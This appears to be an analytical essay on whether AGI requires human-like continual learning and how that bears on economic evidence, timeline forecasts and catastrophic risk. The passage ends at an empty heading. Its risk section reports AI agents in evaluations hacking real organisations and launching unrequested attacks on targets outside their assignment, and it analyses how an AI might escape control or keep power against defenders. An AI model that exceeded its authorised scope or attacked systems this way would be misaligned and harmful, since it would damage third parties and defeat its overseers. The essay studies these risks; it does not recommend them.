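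In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, the small sets of changes that programmers save as they work. They worked on 50% more projects but finished only 30% more releases.

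Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage of production and human effort at the next. In the task model described earlier, that value would limit the rise in output to 26% if people kept half of all tasks and displaced workers found no other work. But an estimate for the stages of software production may not hold for the whole economy. The estimate also doesn't explain why people still do the later stages. Reviewers may have information about the code that a model doesn't have access to, or companies may want a person to be responsible for each release.

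The four studies differ in how much context the AI gets and who provides it.

| Study | Context the AI gets | What the study leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Full instructions and reference files | Extensive tacit knowledge, firms' own software, communication |
| Mazeika and colleagues | The client's brief and input files | Interaction with the client, work that takes time to judge |
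| He and colleagues | A company's real code, plus whatever its developers explain | What the AI could do without those developers |
| Demirer and colleagues | Mostly public code, plus whatever developers explain | Most internal company software |

None of the benchmarks or software studies tests a model that has to learn a firm's unwritten rules by itself. The benchmarks remove those rules from the work, and in the software studies an experienced developer can supply them.

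### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

In his December essay, Patel rejects diffusion lag as an explanation for AI's limited economic impact, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". Borrowing a comparison from Steven Byrnes, he argues that a real AGI could fit into an economy immediately, as skilled, experienced immigrants do, without waiting for the economy to reorganise. He thinks it would be even easier to employ than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and acquire skills that other copies had already learned. An employer who had vetted one copy would also avoid the risk of a bad hire.

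The comparison with immigrants supports Patel less than it seems to. Firms already have contracts, managers and liability rules for human employees, including immigrants, but not for AI agents. Economists have also long found that immigrants tend to start out earning less than comparable native workers, and that the gap often narrows over the years. Learning on the job probably explains some of that narrowing, which supports Patel's wider argument, but the gap also shows that even people can take years to become fully useful in a new economy.

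Electricity is a well-known case of a technology that spread slowly. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Habit was only part of the reason for the delay, since electricity was also more expensive at first.

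Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of reasoning to AI in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and adapting organisations to them. They argue that methods can improve quickly while the later steps are limited by how fast people and institutions change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

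Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, consistent with Patel's view, that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, so developers have to learn from real use in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Missing capability and slow diffusion are therefore partly the same problem. For example, if an insurer spends months writing down its exceptions because a model can't pick them up by itself, the delay looks like slow diffusion from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Patel mainly on what would happen if a model could learn such exceptions by itself. Patel expects firms to adopt such a model very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect delays over safety, responsibility and the redesign of work.

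### Young workers

If AI can replace what people learn from books but not what they learn from experience, it should affect beginners first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen suggested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

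Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. Both happened before AI agents could do much work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly answered this criticism in the original study by comparing workers within the same firm, since higher interest rates should affect the whole firm. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first, whatever AI can do. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found in October 2025 that the overall mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast. The original study's finding could also be correct, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce.

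Even if AI caused the gap, the pattern wouldn't show that models need to learn on the job. Firms slowly reorganising around AI could produce the same gap, because they would find it easier to leave junior posts empty than to dismiss experienced staff.

### Which explanation fares better?

Patel's claim that slow diffusion is only an excuse has the least support. Revenue has grown quickly without human-like learning, and programmers with access to the same models seem to get more from them as they gain practice. The prediction that time and reorganisation will narrow the gap has more support, at least in software. But improvements in the models may have mattered more. The Remote Labor Index is the clearest evidence for this, because its results did not depend on employers adopting anything.

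The learning view's narrower prediction, that AI will remain less useful where knowledge is unwritten, is still plausible. The weak results on old code and GPT-5's trouble with short prompts both fit it, though each has another explanation. The strongest results come from software, where much of the context is already in the files, programs can check much of the work, and workers adopted AI early. Better models, more practice and new ways of organising work also came in the same months, so the existing data can't show how much each contributed.

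A firm could tell these explanations apart by keeping one version of a model for a year and giving it the same work as qualified newcomers and experienced employees. If the model did worse than the newcomers in the first week, it would lack ordinary capability. If it matched them at first but fell behind over the following months, it would lack on-the-job learning. If it kept up with the experienced employees but the firm still made little use of it, the obstacle would be diffusion. The firm could also have half of its teams, chosen at random, write down their unwritten rules and redesign their work around the model. If the unchanged model then caught up with experienced staff only in those teams, reorganisation would have achieved what Patel expects only a better learner to achieve.

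## How does the answer change forecasts of when AGI arrives?

If AGI needs human-like learning, its arrival depends on an invention that nobody has made yet. If it doesn't, more progress of the present kind may be enough. Some invented numbers show how much this can change a forecast. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% if human-like learning is unnecessary and 15% if it is necessary, and let q be the probability that it is necessary. The overall chance is

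P = (1 − q) × 0.60 + q × 0.15

A forecaster with q = 0.2 gets 51% and one with q = 0.8 gets 24%, a difference of 27 points even if they agree about everything else.

The 15% contains another estimate. Let h be the chance that someone invents human-like learning in time, and suppose that AGI then follows with the same 60% chance as before. With h = 0.25 this gives 15%, and the formula becomes

P = 0.60 × [ (1 − q) + q × h ]

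If human-like learning were certain to be invented (h = 1), q would make no difference. So a forecaster can expect AGI soon either because they think human-like learning is unnecessary or because they think it will be invented soon. Hardly anyone publishes values for q or h, and forecasters define AGI differently.

### Published forecasts and their definitions

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That would include finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For instance, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

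Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told Patel to expect the tax agent by the end of 2026. Patel doubted it, partly because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The Remote Labor Index can't show who was right, because it leaves out projects that involve dealing with people. Patel also saw no obvious way to add on-the-job learning to existing models, but he noted that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

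He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030. The computing power used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and he thought there would be too little chip supply, electricity and money to sustain that growth. If he is right and AGI isn't invented this decade, it could take much longer to arrive.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two", defining it as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He may no longer hold these estimates, since Mowshowitz (2026) includes him in *Quickly, There's No Time* among the people who moved to shorter timelines in November 2026.

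Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he listed continual learning among several things that models lacked. But Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

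Douglas was far more optimistic, predicting that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December that had not visibly happened. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the models that firms use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, but research also suggests that the problem remains unsolved. The gains in the November experiment covered by The Rio Times did not accumulate, and when Richard Sutton told Sequoia Capital in October that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", he was talking about what his ideas could achieve. Douglas never defined "satisfying", and AI companies have models they haven't released. But if the phrase has its ordinary meaning, that a product keeps getting better at a user's work, his prediction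 looks likely to fail.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. In its July 2026 list of AGI questions, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker definition requires one system to pass a Turing test, do well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play, which is a generous limit by human standards. The stronger definition also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so some of the four-year gap may be due more to the difficulty of physical manipulation than to learning.

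*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates. Its experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

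The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its forecasts furthest. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company that has one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

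These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | Likely in 2027 |
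| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | A small business's taxes, start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Human-like learning on the job | Even odds by 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | Median October 2032 |
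| Karpathy, October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About a decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |

On the illustrative scale, P ranges from 15% to 60%. The AI Futures Project's range reaches 60% by the end of 2027, so even q = 0 would not reproduce its higher estimates without a more optimistic view of everything else. The institute's experts probably fall below 15%. An 80% chance of AGI this century with a median of 2050 means roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is 7% or 8% by the end of 2030 if spread evenly over the years from 2026. Disagreement about learning can explain a good part of the spread between forecasts but, with these numbers, not all of it.

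### What METR's time horizons measure

Many short forecasts draw on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b controls how steeply success falls, and H is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it reliably completes tasks of that length. If b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 90% of the time only on tasks shorter than two hours.

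METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above that unreliable with its present tasks. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and every 89 days after 2024. Later estimates by others are around four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month or year on these dates:

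| Doubling time | 167 hours (a month) | 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Such an extrapolation may or may not assume that on-the-job learning is unnecessary, depending on what makes long tasks hard. Suppose a task is a chain of one-hour steps, each of which needs only the result of the step before. A model with a 16-hour horizon then fails about 4.2% of steps. To reach a one-month horizon, it has to cut that rate to 0.4%, which takes more reliability but no learning on the job. Other long tasks depend on what the worker finds out along the way. For these, the extrapolation assumes that models will keep getting better at learning within a session, or at managing without it, as fast as the horizon has grown so far.

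We can learn little from METR's tasks about which kind most work resembles, because the people METR times usually have the right skills but no experience of the particular project. In its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. So a task that takes a newcomer an hour may take an experienced colleague three to twelve minutes. The horizon is therefore a comparison between models and people in their first week on a project, while the learning view is mostly about what happens after that.

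Horizons also vary greatly by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but hours or days at 90% reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work at those companies are much shorter than the famous charts imply. At 80% success, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. These differences are a good reason not to read the table above as a forecast for whole jobs. They don't show that a lack of human-like learning is what shortens horizons in real work, because real tasks also have vaguer goals and are harder to check.

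The AI Futures Project changed its main method in August 2026, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would do. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially, the time left is

months = doubling time × log₂[ (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) ]

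Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would move to spring 2030.

Uplift has an advantage over horizons here, because programmers measure it in their own codebases. If a model's inability to learn those codebases makes it less useful, that already lowers present uplift. But the extrapolation assumes that this weakness won't become a bigger obstacle as AI takes over more of the work.

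### Forecasts from the human brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. She estimated the computation required using several biological anchors. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds, or 32 years. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors at about 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors fell between these two and assumed a network of roughly the brain's size that learned as inefficiently as existing machines. After weighting the anchors and projecting costs, Cotra reached a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

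The choice of anchor depended partly on how efficiently a machine was expected to learn. The lifetime anchor fits a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, while the larger network anchors fit one that learns less efficiently and makes up for it with more data and computation. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs, much as a bird's energy use is little guide to an aeroplane's. He also expected AGI to come from methods nobody had yet invented, whose computing needs nobody could estimate. Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about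 2010. The size of today's training runs supports part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations. In 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 times as many. If a lifetime's computation were enough without a person's way of learning, AGI should have arrived some time ago.

### Could machines that learn poorly invent better learning?

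This question connects the capability view and the learning view, because AI that can do AI research without learning as people do might invent human-like learning itself. In that case, h could be high even if q is close to 1.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to expect AI research to be automated end to end. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

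In his 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt wrote that he expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning efficiently on the job. He reasoned that companies can make up for inefficient learning with more practice tasks and computation, and can share what one copy of an AI learns with all the others. This approach suits AI research because much of it involves writing code and running experiments with numerical results.

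He also argues that a system that learned as efficiently as the best people, using no more computation than the brain, could go through thousands of lifetimes of learning in a single large training run and would almost immediately far exceed human ability. So anyone who expects a period in which AI is roughly as good as people at research must also expect that AI to learn less efficiently or use more computation. This doesn't prove that the period will come, because human-like learning might arrive first or automation might stall.

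In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which researchers have sought for most of a century. He compared the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He left the question open in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he criticised both people who dismiss any speed-up from AI and people who assume that it will produce a godlike machine.

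The joke holds only if an inventor needs the ability it is trying to invent. Evolution produced human learning without learning as people do, though it took a very long time. A better version of Patel's doubt is that a new theory of learning may require months of work on ideas that no textbook covers, with no clear measure of progress and few chances to try again. Some of the research is easier, because a program can measure how much data a small network needs and run thousands of variations. But a method that works for a small network may fail for a large one, and large experiments are slow and expensive.

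Another reason for doubt comes from the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who argues, in Patel's account, that the more important thing evolution produced was the brain's loss functions, the internal goals that determine what it learns. If these are numerous and peculiar, an automated researcher may not be able to work them out from experiments on computers and might need detailed maps of brains, which people have to produce in laboratories. But a machine may not need the brain's particular goals to learn equally well, and the genome is small enough to suggest that the full set can't be enormously complicated.

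The most detailed defence of the automated route is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Its milestone is the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects those AIs to be faster, more numerous and better read than people, but worse at learning from little data. They would know today's methods from millions of human explanations and examples. When they invented a new method, no such material would exist, and their skill could fall below the human level again. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". The AIs could recover by writing their own examples or improving how they learn, but research would slow down.

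Forethought doesn't think the tax would stop progress from accelerating. As an invented example, suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If the tax makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still quicker than the last. That holds only if the tax stays about the same. If it instead multiplied the times by 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4, each advance would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought argues that every new method starts with the same lack of human material, which is plausible, but later ideas could be harder to explain.

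Forethought also replies to the worry that a learning method discovered in a data centre wouldn't work outside it. It argues that learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. With human-like efficiency, AI could learn each job from a manageable amount of data. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Critics answer that companies don't have the data for most kinds of work, and that often nobody has ever recorded it, so a more efficient learner would have little to learn from.

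Forethought concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

AI companies' own figures show rapid change. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI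 aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.72 times, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. In their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of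 only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. In informal polls, employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would speed up much less, because engineers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

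METR mostly observed people doing research with AI assistance, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The acceleration therefore supports Greenblatt's claim that poor learners can be very useful in research, but it doesn't yet show that they can do research without people.

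Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents in a more independent role in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the research in both cases. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. This fits the idea that judgement is harder to automate than engineering. But the study covers only two cases, and both models are older than those used in METR's latest estimate.

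Other evidence suggests that judgement is improving too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. The tasks had answers that researchers could verify, so they again left out the kind of judgement Patel means. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that months-long research projects will be automated around mid-2028. Like the METR trend, these extrapolations assume that the abilities long projects require will keep improving at the recent pace.

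None of these measures tests whether AI can find a better way to learn. A company could double its speed by improving data, code and training for the present kind of model without coming closer to one that learns on the job. A more direct test would be to give AI systems only 200 million tokens, about what a person hears and reads before adulthood, and ask them to design a training method that learns far more from those tokens than any human-designed method does. The gains would have to hold for large networks and unfamiliar kinds of data. For existing methods, a reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website usefully proposes checking whether models trained on more practice tasks pick up new ones faster after release, with no further training.

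The answer matters most to people who are confident in the learning view. In the invented numbers, suppose automated research would raise h, the chance of inventing human-like learning by the end of 2030, from 25% to 75%.

| Chance of the invention (h) | P with q = 0.2 | P with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 24% |
| 50% | 54% | 36% |
| 75% | 57% | 48% |

With h at 75%, the gap between the two forecasters shrinks from 27 points to 9. The middle row fits someone who thinks automated research is as likely as not to have this effect. But q and h may not be independent. If AGI needs human-like learning because difficult, unfamiliar work requires it, then inventing that kind of learning may be difficult and unfamiliar enough to require it too, and the forecaster with q = 0.8 has reason to stay near the top row.

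## How does the answer change the assessment of catastrophic risk?

If AGI needs human-like learning, that is a reason to think a catastrophic risk from AI is distant only when the risk requires general intelligence. People who think AGI needs such learning sometimes extend the conclusion to all catastrophic risk from AI. The three threats that come up most often depend on human-like learning to very different degrees: people could use AI for cyber or biological attacks, AI agents could escape the control of the people running them, and AI could improve itself too fast for anyone to respond.

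### Danger without general intelligence

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) prefers arguments about AI risk of the form "A or B or C could happen", where any one of them would be bad enough. Much writing on the subject instead concentrates on one story, in which a group builds AGI and the AGI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala accepts that this could happen but thinks focusing on it is a mistake, because the story has so many details that critics can fairly call it unlikely, and because people who focus on it may overlook other routes to disaster.

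In the book chapter behind that post, Sotala also questions whether a dangerous AI has to be superintelligent. It may only need a "crucial capability", an ability that could lead to a catastrophe, and such abilities could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. An AI can therefore be dangerous because of some abilities even if it is far worse than people at others. For instance, the office system that can't learn new accounting software might still break into computers better than any person.

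Some invented probabilities show what this means for someone who holds the learning view. If three routes to catastrophe are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 4% from misuse, 5% from loss of control and 6% from rapid self-improvement. If these risks are independent, the total is 14.3%. If a lack of human-like learning lowers the risk from loss of control to 3% and from self-improvement to 1%, but leaves misuse unchanged, the total falls to 7.8%, which is still more than half the original risk. Real routes to catastrophe are not independent and nobody knows their probabilities, but a sceptic about LLMs still has to consider each threat separately.

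### Attacks by people using AI

Of the catastrophic risks, misuse depends least on how the AI learns, because a human attacker can do the learning. The attacker chooses the aim, remembers what has happened and changes the plan when something goes wrong, so the model only has to be good at the parts the attacker can't do.

Hacking also suits existing training methods. A program can check whether a simulated break-in worked, and a developer can restart the simulation from the same point thousands of times. Patel says RLVR needs both of these properties. Someone who accepts his argument about lawsuits should therefore expect rapid progress in hacking, even without human-like learning.

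OpenAI's assessments fit that expectation. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a model as having "High" cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at the top level, "Critical". Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI made both judgements before it released the models widely, so they didn't depend on anything the models might learn on the job. OpenAI was rating its own products, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of danger when the rating restricts what it can sell.

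The evidence on biological attacks is more mixed. Anthropic wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

The best evidence on beginners is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks and let about half of them use LLMs, while the others had only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the primary outcome, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the LLM group's higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks.

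The trial gives good reason not to treat a model's score on written biology questions as a measure of what a beginner could do with its help. But it doesn't show that the help is worthless. The two percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and it used models from mid-2025. It also tested how well novices learn from a model rather than how well the model itself learns. A continual learner that had watched many beginners fail might have given better advice, but the novices would still have needed hands-on practice.

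### Agents that escape control

Loss of control can mean anything from an incident that people contain after some harm to a permanent takeover. Models that do not learn as people do have already caused incidents at the milder end. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

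The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in simulation, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack, without being asked, on targets outside its assignment through software the targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so these rates don't apply to the public product, but they suggest that unrequested attacks can become more common as models become more capable.

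To go from incidents like these to a takeover, the models may need to adapt to new situations in ways they can't. To take power and keep it, an AI would have to beat people who fight back by disconnecting machines, changing passwords, inventing new defences and no longer trusting messages that might be fake. Many of these responses would be new, so the AI could not have practised against them. A system that can only recombine what it learned in training might therefore win at first but lose over the following weeks, like a game-playing program whose human opponent eventually works out its patterns. If this argument is right, such systems are less dangerous than their test scores suggest.

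*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the main premise, although its author is worried about AGI. The essay argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that a system without it lacks "truly transformative capabilities". Like Sutton and Javed, the author assumes that the world is too big for any agent to hold in mind, but concludes that an agent must be able to model anything.

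The essay gives a small example of what LLMs do instead. If a prompt defines an invented word as −1, a model can work out that 3 plus the word is 2. That is a kind of learning, but according to the essay, the model only fills a blank in a procedure it already has. With enough of these procedures, it can handle almost any prompt even if it can't develop new procedures.

The argument has several weaknesses when applied to takeover. Defenders can adapt only if they have time, and a fast attack may do its damage before they understand it. Models also adapt within a session. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, and an agent with a long context and good notes could carry some lessons from one day to the next. In the essay's terms, this would count as filling in blanks, but if it worked, that distinction would hardly matter to a defender.

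An AI could also cause a catastrophe without gaining lasting power, for example by wrecking much of civilisation and being unable to run what remained. Sotala's chapter covers different levels of strategic advantage for this reason. The argument from adaptation is therefore most persuasive about a permanent takeover by AI acting alone. It gives little reassurance about a single devastating attack, and almost none about an attack directed by people.

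A contest in a sealed copy of a company's network could refute this argument. For three months, experienced defenders would keep changing the network and their methods in ways that appear in no training data, while an AI with fixed weights, a long context and notes tried to keep its access. If the argument is right, the AI will do well at first and then steadily worse. If it still did well at the end, against defenders who knew its earlier tactics, the lack of human-like learning would offer little protection in this kind of conflict. The institute's percentages can't settle this, because success in a single run doesn't show how well an attacker would do in its third month.

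### Self-improvement and sudden jumps

Whether rapid self-improvement requires human-like learning depends mostly on whether automated AI research requires it. If systems that learn inefficiently can still do the research, rapid self-improvement can begin without human-like learning and may later produce it. If they can't, people will have to invent systems that learn better before rapid self-improvement can begin.

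Waiting for that invention is not necessarily safer. Steven Byrnes, who argues that an LLM can't learn lifelong learning by imitation, expects LLMs never to become superintelligent. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a different, brain-like kind of AI will do so with very little warning. He estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate its first impressive results from superintelligence. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on the present kind of AI. He thinks the jump could happen even without AI improving itself, because the new learning method would be powerful enough.

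Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex is a fairly uniform structure repeated many times, and the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. This is good evidence that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists, but much weaker evidence about how many years of engineering lie between a first working version and superintelligence, because evolution gives no measure of engineering effort.

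### Behaviour that changes after testing

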